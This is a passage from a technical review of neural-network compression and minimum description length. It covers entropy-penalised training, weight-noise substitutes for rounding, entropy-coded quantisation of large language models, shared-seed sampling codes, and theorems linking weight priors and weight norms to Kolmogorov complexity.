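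An arithmetic coder comes close to this total by encoding the list of weights as one number. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per grid value, each as wide as that value's probability. The first weight selects a segment, which the coder divides in the same proportions for the second weight, and so on. After six weights, the remaining interval has width ½ · ½ · ⅙ · ½ · ⅙ · ⅙ = 1/1728. Any number inside it identifies the list, and 12 binary digits are enough to specify such a number.

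A code with a separate codeword for every weight needs at least one bit per weight, but an arithmetic coder can use less. If one weight in a hundred is non-zero, an arithmetic coder can record which ones are non-zero in 0.08 bits per weight, or 8.1 bits per non-zero weight. An ideal code for their positions would use the same number of bits, so the entropy of the rounded weights already includes the bits needed for the positions.

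The receiver also needs the grid values and their frequencies. In *Entropy-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Wiedemann, Marban and colleagues (2018) allow log₂ n bits for each frequency in a network of n weights, plus the bits for each value. For 430,000 weights, 33 values and 32 bits per value, this adds about 1,700 bits. The addition is constant for a fixed number of grid values, so training only has to minimise the data cost plus λnH, where λ = 1 gives the two-part code.

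The entropy of the rounded weights depends only on how often each value occurs. Shuffling the weights stops the network from working but leaves the entropy unchanged, so the penalty doesn't account for repeated rows or other patterns in the weights' arrangement. The entropy is also a step function of the unrounded weights, so it has no useful gradient.

### Noise in place of rounding

The usual substitute adds random noise to the weights instead of rounding them. We can measure weights in grid steps, so that the grid values are whole numbers, and write p for the density of the weights before rounding. A weight rounds to n if it lies within half a step of n, which has probability

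$$P(n) = \int_{n-1/2}^{n+1/2} p(w)\,dw.$$

Now add independent noise u, uniform between −½ and ½. The noisy weight can only land at v if the original weight was within half a step of v, and the noise has density 1 over its whole range. The density of the noisy weight is therefore

$$\tilde p(v) = \int_{v-1/2}^{v+1/2} p(w)\,dw.$$

The two integrals are equal at v = n, so the noisy density equals the probability of the rounded value at every grid point. It varies continuously in between. *Neural-based Compression Scheme for Solar Image Data* (2023) derives this for image compression, where the technique was already common.

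During training, one fits a smooth density q to the noisy weights and adds −log₂ q(w + u) to the loss for each weight. Averaged over the noise, the slope of this penalty is

$$-\log_2 q\!\left(w+\tfrac12\right) + \log_2 q\!\left(w-\tfrac12\right),$$

the difference in code length between two points one grid step apart. Suppose the weights follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one step. The value 0 then takes 1.38 bits and the value 1 takes 2.05 bits. For a weight at 0.5, on the boundary between them, the slope is 0.66 bits per step, which is exactly what moving down to 0 would save. Hard rounding gives a slope of zero on either side of that boundary.

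If the density fits the noisy weights perfectly, the average penalty equals the entropy of the rounded weights, averaged over every possible shift of the rounding grid. The actual grid is fixed, so the penalty can be too low or too high. If half the weights are at 0.49 and half at 0.51, they round to different values and take one bit each, but the penalty is only 0.02 bits because few shifts would separate them. If the weights are spread evenly between −½ and ½, they all round to 0 and take no bits, but the penalty is 0.72 bits.

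For weights already on grid points, the penalty never underestimates the code length, but it can overestimate it. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) shows that fitting a density to whole numbers plus uniform noise minimises an upper bound on their code length. The excess can matter when most weights are zero. *Beyond Learned Metadata-based Raw Image Reconstruction* (2023) proves that the penalty has a relatively large lower bound if the fitted density has a minimum width. For example, if q comes from a Gaussian at least a tenth of a step wide, a weight at exactly 0 adds about 0.14 bits during training, although encoding it takes almost none.

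### The straight-through estimator

The network's predictions also depend on rounding, so the data term of the loss needs a substitute gradient too. The straight-through estimator rounds the weights in the forward pass but ignores the rounding in the backward pass. The loss is therefore correct for the rounded network that will be stored, but the gradient is not the true gradient of that loss.

Suppose the loss on the data is (w − 0.3)² for a weight w that is rounded to a whole number. Rounding to 0 is better than rounding to 1, because the loss is 0.09 at 0 and 0.49 at 1. A weight at 0.4 rounds to 0, where the slope of the loss is −0.6, so gradient descent increases the weight. Once the weight passes 0.5, it rounds to 1, where the slope is 1.4, so gradient descent decreases it. With small steps, the weight hovers around 0.5 and rounds to 1 about 30% of the time. If training stops at one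 of those moments, the final value is 1.

With uniform noise, the average cost is (w − 0.3)² + 1/12. The sampled gradient is unbiased for this average, and training moves the weight to 0.3, which correctly rounds to 0. But the average is a biased estimate of the final network's cost, because that network uses rounded weights instead of noisy ones. If the best value were 0.49, the minimum noisy cost would still be 0.083, while rounding to 0 would give 0.24.

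*Soft then Hard* (2021) addresses this mismatch in image compression by training with noise first and switching to real rounding for the final tuning. *Relaxed Quantization for Discretized Neural Networks* (2018) instead smooths the rounding, using the probability that a noisy weight falls nearest to each grid value. If the noise is too small, these probabilities become step functions again and block the gradient, but too much noise prevents training from converging.

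### Entropy-constrained training

Wiedemann and colleagues derived the entropy penalty from the MDL principle and made it differentiable with soft assignments. A soft assignment gives each weight a probability of taking each grid value, and this probability falls off as a Gaussian with the distance between the two. In the six-weight example, with a Gaussian width of 0.1, the weight at 0.31 has a 95% probability of becoming 0.5 and a 5% probability of becoming 0. Moving the weight to 0.26 changes these probabilities to 62% and 38%, although ordinary rounding would still give 0.5.

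The penalty is the entropy of the distribution obtained by averaging these probabilities over all the weights. It equals the weight KL plus the posterior entropy, so it does not reward noise in the weights. Wiedemann and colleagues used the local reparameterisation trick for the data term. After training, each weight takes its most probable value.

They conjectured that once the relaxed loss is low enough, it is an upper bound on the loss of the rounded network. Part of their argument is that rounding can't increase the entropy, but this isn't true in general. If half the weights are certain to be 0 and the other half have a 51% probability of being 1, the entropy of the averaged distribution is 0.82 bits. After rounding, the weights are split evenly between 0 and 1, and the entropy is 1 bit. In their experiments, though, the rounded network always had the lower entropy.

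The data cost was a bigger problem. On LeNet-5, the method made the network 235 times smaller, with an error of 0.97%. On VGG-16, a CIFAR-10 network with about 15 million weights, the rounded network had a higher loss than the noisy one throughout training. The final network was 95 times smaller but had an error of 14.3%. Wiedemann and colleagues suggest that with millions of noisy weights, training almost never samples a network close to the rounded one. Removing some weights with variational dropout beforehand reduced the error to 10.9%, with the final network 71 times smaller than the original.

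Weights can have low entropy even if few of them are zero. The last layer of their LeNet-5 used many different values and was not sparse, yet it had a short code. A penalty on non-zero weights would not favour such a solution.

### Learning the grid

Oktay, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Model Compression by Entropy Penalized Reparameterization*, combined the two substitutes, using uniform noise for the entropy and the straight-through estimator for the loss on the data. They acknowledge that the straight-through gradient is biased but say it works well in practice.

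Their file stores whole numbers, which a small trainable function converts into weights. In the simplest version, the function multiplies each number by a scale and adds a shift. Training can then shrink the whole numbers and increase the scale, which makes the grid of possible weights coarser. This lowers the entropy of the whole numbers, and can continue until the loss of precision harms the predictions. For the 3 × 3 filters in image networks, the function also applies a Fourier transform, so that rounding acts on a filter's frequency components instead of its nine entries.

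A small neural network represents the density q for each group of parameters. If every parameter had its own density, q could put all its probability on that parameter's value and the penalty would vanish, but the file would have to include all the densities. Oktay and colleagues therefore used a few large groups and counted their probability tables in the file size. The arithmetic coder added less than 1% to the theoretical length.

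They compressed ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier, from 46.7 MB to 1.97 MB, or about 1.35 bits per weight, with no change in its 30.0% error. Without the Fourier transform, the file was 2.78 MB at the same error. Even the 1.97 MB file is too large to compress ImageNet's training labels, since listing all 1.28 million of them without a model takes about 1.6 MB.

### Language models near two bits per weight

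Training a large language model from scratch with an entropy penalty would take enormous computation, so recent methods usually compress a trained model instead. They replace the data's description length with a measure of how much compression changes the weights.

EntQuant, the method in *Float8@2bits*, rounds weights to an 8-bit format and then compresses them with an entropy coder. A fixed 2-bit format allows only four values, but EntQuant at 2 bits per weight keeps about 35 distinct values in an average layer of LLaMA-2 7B. The coder gives common values short codes, while rare large weights can still use the 8-bit range.

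For each matrix, EntQuant minimises the relative error in the weights plus λ times the sum of the absolute rounded values. When the rounded values are whole numbers, this sum limits their entropy. If they average 1 in absolute value, their entropy can't exceed 2.54 bits, and at an average of 0.5 the limit is 1.74 bits. The entropy can be much lower than the limit, since a matrix whose entries are all 5 has a large sum and zero entropy. The bound is also of little use for EntQuant's default format, whose values are much closer together near zero. For that format the penalty is a heuristic, supported mainly by the finding that λ and the resulting entropy had nearly the same relationship in every model tested.

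The optimiser adjusts only one scale per row of a matrix, which keeps it fast. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights but only 4,096 scales. If a row contains the weights 0.9, −0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, dividing them by a scale of 0.1 gives 9, −4, 2 and 1. Dividing by 0.5 and rounding to whole numbers gives 2, −1, 0 and 0, which have lower entropy but larger errors. The optimiser can't move an individual weight to a value that takes fewer bits to encode, but it needs no training data and compresses a model with 70 billion weights in under ten minutes.

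The table gives average accuracy on eight standard tasks, in per cent.

| Model | 16 bits | 3 bits | 2.1 bits | 1.7 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 64.9 | 63.6 | 57.5 | 43.7 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 72.3 | 71.1 | 67.9 | 60.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 68.9 | 66.0 | 52.6 | 36.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B | 73.8 | 72.6 | 68.6 | 35.5 |

EntQuant's scores drop only slightly at 3 bits. At 2.1 bits the large models lose four or five points and the small ones lose more, and at 1.7 bits even LLaMA-3.1 70B fails. HQQ, another method that needs no data, scored about 30% on all four models at a nominal 2 bits with its most compact setting. QuIP#, which uses data and retraining, scored 70.9% on five of the tasks with LLaMA-2 70B, compared with 68.6% for EntQuant, but took around 50 hours on eight processors. Models compressed with EntQuant run 1.5 to 2 times slower than uncompressed ones because their weights have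 to be decoded each time.

In *Neural Weight Compression for Language Models*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder and a decoder network to compress weights. The encoder turns each chunk of 16 weights into a few numbers, which the method rounds and entropy-codes, and the decoder reconstructs the chunk. They trained both networks on the weights of Llama 3-8B, with a penalty on code length and uniform noise in place of rounding. The loss also penalises reconstruction errors, more heavily in columns that multiply large inputs, because errors there change the model's output most. During compression, the method adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for errors in the ones it has already encoded.

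The same encoder and decoder worked on other model families without retraining. On four reasoning benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0% uncompressed and 69.0% at 3.94 bits per weight, compared with 67.7% for QTIP, a strong method that uses a fixed 4 bits. The advantage was clearest between 4 and 6 bits, which Ryu and colleagues attribute to entropy coding. On fine grids, simple rounding followed by an ideal entropy coder stays within about a quarter of a bit of the theoretical limit, while methods with a fixed number of bits fall further behind as that number grows, especially when a few weights are very large.

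When only the grid spacing is adjustable, it can sometimes be chosen without a gradient. *EntroPack* (Zhang, Duan and Chen, 2026) estimates the file size from a sample of rows and repeatedly narrows the range of possible spacings until the estimate matches a target. At a target of 4 bits per weight on an image generator, its weight error was about 24% lower than NF4's, a fixed 4-bit format. It also rounds eight weights at a time to points on a lattice, so the improvement doesn't come from entropy coding alone.

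### The entropy of singular values

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, penalise a different entropy, which measures how many independent directions a weight matrix uses. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row, and its singular values σᵢ give the strengths of these patterns. Dividing the singular values by their sum gives fractions $\bar\sigma_i$ that add up to one, with entropy

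$$H_{\text{svd}} = -\sum_i \bar\sigma_i \ln \bar\sigma_i.$$

The exponential of this entropy is the effective rank. Three equal singular values give an effective rank of 3, while values of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.9. The singular values change continuously with the weights, so this penalty has a gradient without rounding or noise.

A low-rank matrix can have a short description. A 128 by 512 matrix has 65,536 entries, but if its rank is 10, ten columns and ten rows describe it with 6,400 numbers. However, H_svd isn't a code length. The identity matrix has the highest possible spectral entropy for its size and a very short description. A matrix of rank one has zero spectral entropy, but its row and column may contain hundreds of numbers that each need many digits.

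DeMoss and colleagues tested the penalty on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later generalises to new ones. They trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 113, using 20% or 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. To estimate each network's description length, they searched for the low-rank approximation and rounding that compressed best while changing the loss by less than a set amount, then ran an ordinary file compressor on the result. The regularised networks' description length rose during memorisation and fell as they began to generalise. The unregularised networks' description length stayed high, and they never generalised.

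It isn't clear how much the spectral penalty contributed. DeMoss and colleagues combined it with weight noise and weight decay, and networks trained with weight decay alone also grokked. Networks trained with the full combination had the lowest effective rank and the shortest descriptions, but the noise could be partly responsible. The resulting bounds on test error were all vacuous. When 20% of the examples are used for training, their answers take only about 17,400 bits to send without a model, so a network would need a very short description to beat that.

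*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) also studies grokking but uses "spectral entropy" to mean a property of the network's activations, so it doesn't test this penalty on weights.

### Sending a sample without rounding

MIRACLE, the shared-seed method of Havasi and colleagues, does not round the weights. It sends a noisy weight setting with a code length close to the weight KL, and does not need the training labels that the bits-back argument requires.

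The earlier example of a noisy weight, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, shows how this works. With a standard Gaussian prior, its weight KL is 1.93 nats, or 2.79 bits, and e^1.93 is about 7. We can round this up to 8 candidates. The sender and receiver use the same random seed to draw eight values from the prior:

−1.21, 0.47, 0.88, −0.35, 1.62, 0.09, −0.74, 0.61.

The sender gives each candidate w a probability proportional to Q(w)/P(w), which corrects for the candidates having come from the prior instead of the posterior. Here 0.47 gets 62%, 0.61 gets 38%, and the other six together get less than 0.1%. She picks one at random with these probabilities and sends its position in the list. The receiver regenerates the list and looks up the value to full precision. Sending the position takes 3 bits, whereas sending the weight on a grid of spacing 0.001 took 11.5 bits.

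This list was lucky, because eight draws from the prior include a value within 0.1 of 0.5 only 44% of the time. With 64 draws, the chance rises to 99%, but the position then takes 6 bits. Havasi and colleagues acknowledge that the theory calls for somewhat more than e^KL candidates, though e^KL worked well in their experiments. The overhead matters less when many weights are coded together. *Requential Coding* (2026) cites a method that draws exactly from the posterior in at most KL + log₂(1 + KL) + 5 bits on average. This limit is 9.7 bits for a KL of 2.79 bits and 1,015 bits for a KL of 1,000 bits.

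Encoding a network with a weight KL of 12,000 bits all at once would take 2^12,000 candidates, so MIRACLE divides the weights at random into blocks and gives each block the same small number of bits. For LeNet-5, Havasi and colleagues used 20 bits per block, so the sender draws 2^20, or about a million, candidates for each one. A file of about 12,000 bits then needs around 600 blocks and more than 600 million candidates, which a computer can handle.

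Each block has its own coefficient on the weight KL. Training raises the coefficient when the block exceeds its budget and lowers it when the block is below. This keeps each block near its budget, so the file size is known before training starts. After encoding a block, the sender fixes its weights and continues training the rest, so that later blocks can compensate for a poor choice of weights. Havasi and colleagues found this crucial for good performance. *Minimal Random Code Learning with Mean-KL Parameterization* (2023) sets the KL of each distribution directly instead of adjusting it gradually, and training converges in half as many steps.

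The table compares file sizes and test errors. The sizes for MIRACLE on VGG-16 are corrected figures that Oktay and colleagues report. The original paper gave 135 and 384 kB.

| Method | LeNet-5 size | LeNet-5 error | VGG-16 size | VGG-16 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1,720 kB | 0.7% | 60 MB | 6.6% |
| Wiedemann and colleagues, best VGG-16 error | about 8.2 kB | 0.90% | about 850 kB | 10.9% |
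| Oktay and colleagues | 2.84 kB | 0.9% | 101 kB | 10.0% |
| MIRACLE, smallest file | 1.52 kB | 0.96% | 168 kB | 10.0% |
| MIRACLE, lowest error | 3.03 kB | 0.69% | 417 kB | 6.6% |

MIRACLE gave the smallest LeNet-5 file, 1,110 times smaller than the original. On VGG-16, rounding with an entropy penalty gave a smaller file than MIRACLE did at the same error. MIRACLE also made some weights share values, which typically improved its compression by a factor of about 1.5, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of avoiding rounding.

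MIRACLE's LeNet-5 file takes about 12,000 bits, while Blier and Ollivier's variational code took 22,200 bits for the weights and the MNIST labels together. MIRACLE gives the shorter total if correcting this network's predictions takes less than about 0.17 bits per training label, which seems likely at an error near 1%. So 22,200 bits is probably not the limit for noisy weights. The results are worse on CIFAR-10, where the smallest VGG-16 file in the table takes about 800,000 bits, nearly five times as many as the labels take without a model.

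Sending a sample works especially well when the receiver already has a good prior. *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes* (2026) describes its use in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. Each device learns a probability of keeping each weight in a fixed random network, then sends a random selection of weights drawn from those probabilities. Sending the selection directly takes about one bit per weight. Using the server's current probabilities as the prior reduced this by a factor of up to 82, because each device's probabilities differ only slightly from the server's.

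## Penalties linked to the length of the shortest program

The number of non-zero weights and the entropy of rounded weights do not account for repeated structure in a network, such as a second layer that exactly copies the first. The ideal penalty would be the length of the shortest program that computes the same function as the network, because a program can exploit any computable pattern. Nobody can compute that length exactly, but recent theorems connect it to two smooth quantities, the weight KL under a mixture prior and the ordinary size of the weights.

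### Kolmogorov complexity and its constant

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A string that repeats 01 a million times has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. For a function f, K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f on every input.

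The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant. To run a Python program in another language, one can put a Python interpreter in front of it, which adds the same number of bits to every program. Similarly, any computable code has a decoder of some fixed length c, and the decoder followed by a codeword is a program. So if the code describes x in L(x) bits, then K(x) ≤ L(x) + c.

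No general method can compute K(x), because some programs run forever and no such method can identify all of them. The length of any program that prints x is still an upper bound on K(x). If only programs that finish within a set number of steps and amount of memory are considered, the length of the shortest one that prints x falls towards K(x) as those limits grow.

For real data sets, the constant between two languages can be larger than the code length for the data. A 10 kB interpreter takes 80,000 bits, while Blier and Ollivier's variational code encoded all the MNIST labels in 22,200 bits. With a constant that large, the choice of language could determine which network counts as the simplest explanation of MNIST.

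*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates the problem with arithmetic modulo 19. Suppose an unknown function returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which gives 0 for 0. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits, and it gives 9 for 0. The first formula is shorter in ordinary notation, but the second would be shorter in a language that had it built in. The paper also cites a proof that a suitable choice of language can give a prior based on program length any distribution over the strings of one chosen length.

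One way to justify choosing one programming language over another is to measure a program's length relative to all the information the learner already has. The words "Text of Hamlet" are a full description for someone who has memorised the play, but anyone else needs the whole text. With length measured this way, a predictor can provably beat the ideal one only to the extent that its own code contains extra information about the data. However, the ideal predictor remains impossible to compute.

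### What an asymptotically optimal code is

Shaw and colleagues looked for a code for transformer weights with the same guarantee as Kolmogorov complexity. They call a two-part code universal if, on any data set, its shortest total length exceeds that of any other two-part code by at most a constant. For this to hold, the model must be able to compute every computable function f with some setting of its weights, and the prior must give at least one setting that computes f a code length of at most K(f) plus a constant.

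Only one weight setting per function needs a short code. The others can take far more bits, which makes the condition much easier to meet in a network where many settings compute the same function. The code is therefore suitable for training but not for measuring existing networks, because the weights of a network trained with a different objective could have a very long code even if its function is simple.

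A real transformer has a limited number of layers and a limited context, so it can't compute every computable function. Shaw and colleagues therefore define a family of codes, one for each limit R on time and memory. The family is asymptotically optimal if, for every limit and every data set,

$$\min_w \big[L_R(w) + L(\text{labels}\mid\text{inputs}, w)\big] \;\le\; \min_f \big[K_R(f) + L(\text{labels}\mid\text{inputs}, f)\big] + c,$$

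where K_R(f) is the length of the shortest program for f that stays within the limit. The constant c must not depend on the data or on R. This is a strict condition, because a larger R usually means more weights. A code that uses even a hundredth of a bit for each additional weight fails it.

### A transformer that runs a program

To prove that such codes exist, Shaw and colleagues constructed transformers that simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. They used ALTA, a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformer weights. The construction works as follows:

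1. The transformer places a row of extra "prompt tokens" in front of its input. Each one represents a position on the machine's tapes.
2. Each prompt token has an embedding, the list of trainable numbers that represents it inside the network. One number in the list holds a bit of the program, as +1 or −1.
3. In each layer, attention heads fetch the symbols that the machine is currently reading. The feed-forward part of the layer looks up the machine's next action and updates the tapes.
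4. All the layers share the same weights, so each layer carries out one step of the machine. A program that runs for 1,000 steps needs 1,002 layers, because the last two convert the machine's output into label probabilities.

The prompt embeddings encode the program, and everything else in the network works as a fixed interpreter. A longer program needs more prompt tokens. A slower program needs more layers, but the extra layers add no new weights.

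The simplest suitable prior gives probability 2^−ℓ to the weights that hold a program of ℓ bits and zero to every setting of the weights outside the construction. This prior satisfies the definition, but gradient descent can't use it because almost every setting has probability zero and therefore an infinite code length.

### How a mixture prior gives the program length

Shaw and colleagues then obtained the same guarantee from a smooth prior. They used mixtures of Gaussians with trainable centres, widths and shares, as Hinton and van Camp did in 1993. A Gaussian in a mixture can become so narrow that it is practically a spike at one value. Each column of the prompt embeddings has its own mixture, which is the same for all the prompt tokens. The table shows the weight KL for a program of ℓ bits.

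| Weights | Prior | Variational posterior | Weight KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program column, first ℓ tokens | Equal spikes at −1 and +1 | One spike, at −1 or +1 | 1 bit each |
| Program column, remaining tokens | Equal spikes at −1 and +1 | Same as the prior | 0 |
| Other prompt columns | One spike at a shared value | Same as the prior | 0 |
| Interpreter | Any mixture that covers the required values | One spike per weight | A constant in total |

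Each program bit adds exactly one bit to the weight KL because its spike coincides with a prior spike that holds half the probability. The remaining tokens in that column take random values, but the machine stops before reading them. The total weight KL is therefore ℓ plus a constant. The receiver also needs the mixture parameters, which add only another constant because the number of mixtures is fixed.

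A single Gaussian prior can't do this. Suppose the receiver decodes a bit from the sign of one noisy weight, with a Gaussian posterior and a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Getting the sign right 99.9% of the time takes at least 1.7 bits, and the figure rises as the permitted error shrinks. The posterior also needs more than one Gaussian, because otherwise the unused program positions couldn't match their two-peaked prior.

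The weight KL is closely linked to the entropy of rounded weights. If every weight takes one of a few values, and the prior has a spike at each value with mass equal to the fraction of weights that take it, the weight KL equals the number of weights times the entropy of the distribution over those values. In the proof, the mixture prior improves on this by letting unused weights stay random, so that they add nothing to the KL.

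Shaw and colleagues also analysed codes without random weights. One rounds the embeddings, shares weights between layers and sends the length of the prompt. This gives a bound of ℓ + log₂ R_s bits, where R_s is the maximum number of prompt tokens. If R_s is a million, the extra term is 20 bits. If the prompt must always have R_s tokens, the bound grows with R_s, however short the program is. Storing the program in the feed-forward weights instead of the prompt makes the bound grow with the square of the program's length.

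These results concern the shortest code that the weights permit, and they would hold even if no training method could find it. Shaw and colleagues point out that simulating a Turing machine makes poor use of a transformer, which can do many calculations in parallel. They use the simulation only to establish a worst case, and the best weights for a given task may be quite different.

### Sampling the objective

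Ullrich and colleagues in 2017 and Achterhold and colleagues in 2018 had already used mixture priors to compress networks by gathering weights around a few values. Shaw and colleagues trained their version by sampling, using the reparameterisation trick for most weights, which have a single Gaussian posterior, with two draws of the weights for each minibatch of 128 examples. Like Blundell and colleagues, they estimated the KL by sampling, with 100 draws.

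The prompt embeddings are harder to sample because each has a posterior with two Gaussians, and a draw must first choose between them. A soft choice, which blends the two, can give a negative estimate of the KL because the blended value can be more probable under a broad prior than under the posterior. A true KL is never negative, so training could lower the loss by exploiting this error. Shaw and colleagues therefore made a hard choice and used a straight-through estimator based on the soft one, which biases the gradient for these weights.

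They multiplied the KL by 0.001 at each step. With 100,000 training examples, the correct multiplier for a minibatch would be 0.00128, so the objective they used is close to the real one.

### The parity experiment

The task was to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or an even number of 1s. The training strings had 1 to 20 digits and the test strings had 21 to 40, so a network had to learn the rule to do well on the test. Shaw and colleagues used a 42-layer transformer and compared random starting weights with weights that ALTA compiled from a short program. The program moves along the string, one position per layer, and flips a stored bit at each 1.

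| Starting weights | Training objective | Weight KL, bits | Data cost, bits | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Maximum likelihood (data cost only) | – | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Variational | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Hand-set | Variational | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The hand-set weights show that the poor result from random weights is due to the optimiser rather than the variational objective. The objective gives the hand-set network a description about 3,200 times shorter than the randomly started network, and the hand-set network follows the rule perfectly on longer strings. Starting from random weights, the optimiser didn't find that network or anything close to it.

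The failure is worse than the accuracy suggests. Each label is either odd or even, so sending all 100,000 without a model takes 100,000 bits, while using the randomly initialized network takes 28 times as many. Training didn't even reach the useless solution that Hinton and van Camp ran into, where every weight stays at its prior and the network learns nothing, which would have scored far better.

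The starting noise may be part of the reason. Shaw and colleagues found that the network fitted the data only if the posteriors began very narrow, with a variance of about 0.00005. The prior's Gaussians began with a variance of 1.3, and a weight with such a narrow posterior adds at least 6.7 bits to the KL against that prior. Training therefore began with a very large weight KL and had to reduce it by making weights less precise where this didn't harm the fit. Plain stochastic gradient descent did worse than Adam, ending with a KL of 2.4 million bits, another 158,000 bits for the data, and 49.6% accuracy on longer strings, which is no better than guessing.

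The experiment supports the objective on only one small task. The hand-set weights give an upper limit on the shortest description, and a shorter one might generalise differently. The compiled network doesn't use its prompt tokens or simulate a Turing machine, so the theorem doesn't predict its score. The KL of 870 bits leaves out the parameters of the mixtures, although it would take a great many of them to bring the total near 100,000 bits.

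### A prior with only one peak

Shaw and colleagues studied a much smaller problem to find out what goes wrong. A network with 4 inputs, 16 hidden units and 4 outputs had to copy four binary digits from input to output. All 148 weights and biases shared a prior with three Gaussians.

A simple solution uses only three values. Eight weights equal 20 and connect each input to its output through one hidden unit, all 20 biases equal −10, and the other 120 weights are zero. A code based on how often each value occurs takes about 128 bits. Training from this solution reduced the weight KL to 99 bits and kept every output correct. The table compares this starting point with random starting weights, for several coefficients on the KL during training. The totals include the full KL, without the coefficient.

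| Starting weights | KL coefficient | Weight KL, bits | Data cost, bits | Total, bits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 3 | 2,640 | 2,640 | 54% |
| Random | 0.1 | 32 | 1,900 | 1,930 | 63% |
| Random | 0.01 | 224 | 112 | 337 | 100% |
| Random | 0.001 | 288 | 54 | 342 | 100% |
| Hand-set | 0.1 | 99 | 0 | 99 | 100% |

With a coefficient of 1, training collapsed to the prior and the outputs were little better than guesses. Smaller coefficients let the network learn the task, but the best total was still more than three times that of the hand-set weights.

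The trained prior explains at least part of the difference. When training started from random weights, the prior's three Gaussians merged into one broad peak, while the hand-set solution has a prior with several narrow peaks. A broad peak can't give common values short codes or pull weights towards separate clusters. The weights have no clusters at the start of training, so a single peak fits them best. Once the Gaussians overlap, they receive similar gradients, so training does little to separate them. Blundell and colleagues kept their prior fixed because of a similar problem.

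Shaw and colleagues call the merging one possible cause of the problem but don't test a remedy. They suggest looking for optimisation methods that prevent it, or for a different family of codes. The merging isn't inevitable, since Nowlan and Hinton's mixtures formed useful clusters from random weights in 1992. However, their weights had no noise and their networks were tiny.

### Weight size and program length

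Weight decay needs no mixtures or sampling, and almost everyone already uses it. Tiberiu Musat proved in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that, in one kind of network, the minimum weight norm indicates the length of the shortest program.

The theorem is about looped transformers, which apply the same block repeatedly and extend their context by one position each time. They can therefore run for as long as a program needs. Every weight must be a multiple of a fixed spacing δ and no larger than a fixed maximum. Take the sum of |w|^p over all the weights, where p = 1 gives the L1 penalty and p = 2 gives the L2 penalty behind weight decay. Then, over all the networks that compute f,

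$$\min_{w} \frac{1}{\delta^p}\sum_i |w_i|^p \;\sim\; \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)},$$

where the symbol ∼ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. N denotes the left-hand side before taking the minimum. Each non-zero weight is at least δ in size, so it adds at least 1 to N, and the network has at most N non-zero weights. Neurons with no incoming non-zero weights do nothing and can be removed, which leaves at most about N neurons. The program then consists of a fixed simulator and a list of the non-zero weights. Each weight's position takes about log₂ N bits to specify, because there are at most about N possible places, and the values together add only a number of bits proportional to N. K(f) is therefore at most about N log₂ N, so N is at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f).

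The other half turns a program into a network. A weight with fixed precision can encode only a few bits in its value, but its position among many zeros can encode many more. Musat's construction stores a program of n bits as a pattern of zeros and δs in a square matrix. Two counters step through the rows and columns to read out the pattern, and a small fixed circuit then runs the program. For large n, the matrix needs about n/log₂ n non-zero weights, and the counters add a negligible number. Since this matches the limit from the first half, neither the construction nor the limit can be improved by more than a proportion that shrinks to zero as n grows.

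The proof shows that, in this setting, the size of the weights is mostly a count of the non-zero weights, like the L0 penalty. The factor of log₂ K comes from the bits needed to specify their positions.

Convergence to the limit is very slow. For an incompressible program of a million bits, K/log₂ K is about 50,000. The formulas in the proof give a matrix with about 2,500 rows and columns and 375,000 non-zero entries. About 146,000 non-zero entries would be enough for a matrix of that size, by an exact count of the possible patterns, but this is still nearly three times K/log₂ K.

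### What the theorem leaves open

According to a further result by Musat, adding the weight penalty to the data cost gives nearly the shortest two-part code, but only with the right coefficient. The weight penalty grows as K/log₂ K, so the coefficient has to compensate for the division by log₂ K. It must be close to log₂ B/δ^p, where B is the best possible total length in bits. Nobody knows B in advance, but a rough estimate is enough, because guessing two million when B is one million only raises the logarithm from about 20 to about 21.

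The result also assumes a global optimum over all weights and network sizes, so it doesn't describe what gradient descent finds. The weights must be multiples of a fixed δ and can't move in small steps. The penalty is smooth only if the weights can take any value, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

The equivalence also doesn't extend from the best network to a whole prior. A Gaussian prior makes small weights more probable, but the equivalence doesn't imply that random weights produce functions with short programs more often. Musat considered increasingly large networks with independent random weights. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with a small total weight become vanishingly rare. If the expected number stays finite, almost no network ever produces output. A useful prior might still exist in the first case, but the theorem doesn't provide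 one.

The weight penalty isn't a code length by itself either. Code lengths proportional to K/log K are too short for the roughly 2^K functions with complexity up to K, because their implied probabilities add up to infinity whatever the constant of proportionality. Hron and colleagues made the same objection to the log-uniform prior. The calibrated penalty can still lead to a network with a short code, because its coefficient grows with the problem.

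### Testing the penalties on exact rules

Abudy and colleagues tested whether penalties on weight size preserve short descriptions in practice. They used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. One is aⁿbⁿ, in which each string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. Others involve matched brackets, nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and a fragment of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep". A network reads each string one symbol at a time and predicts the next.

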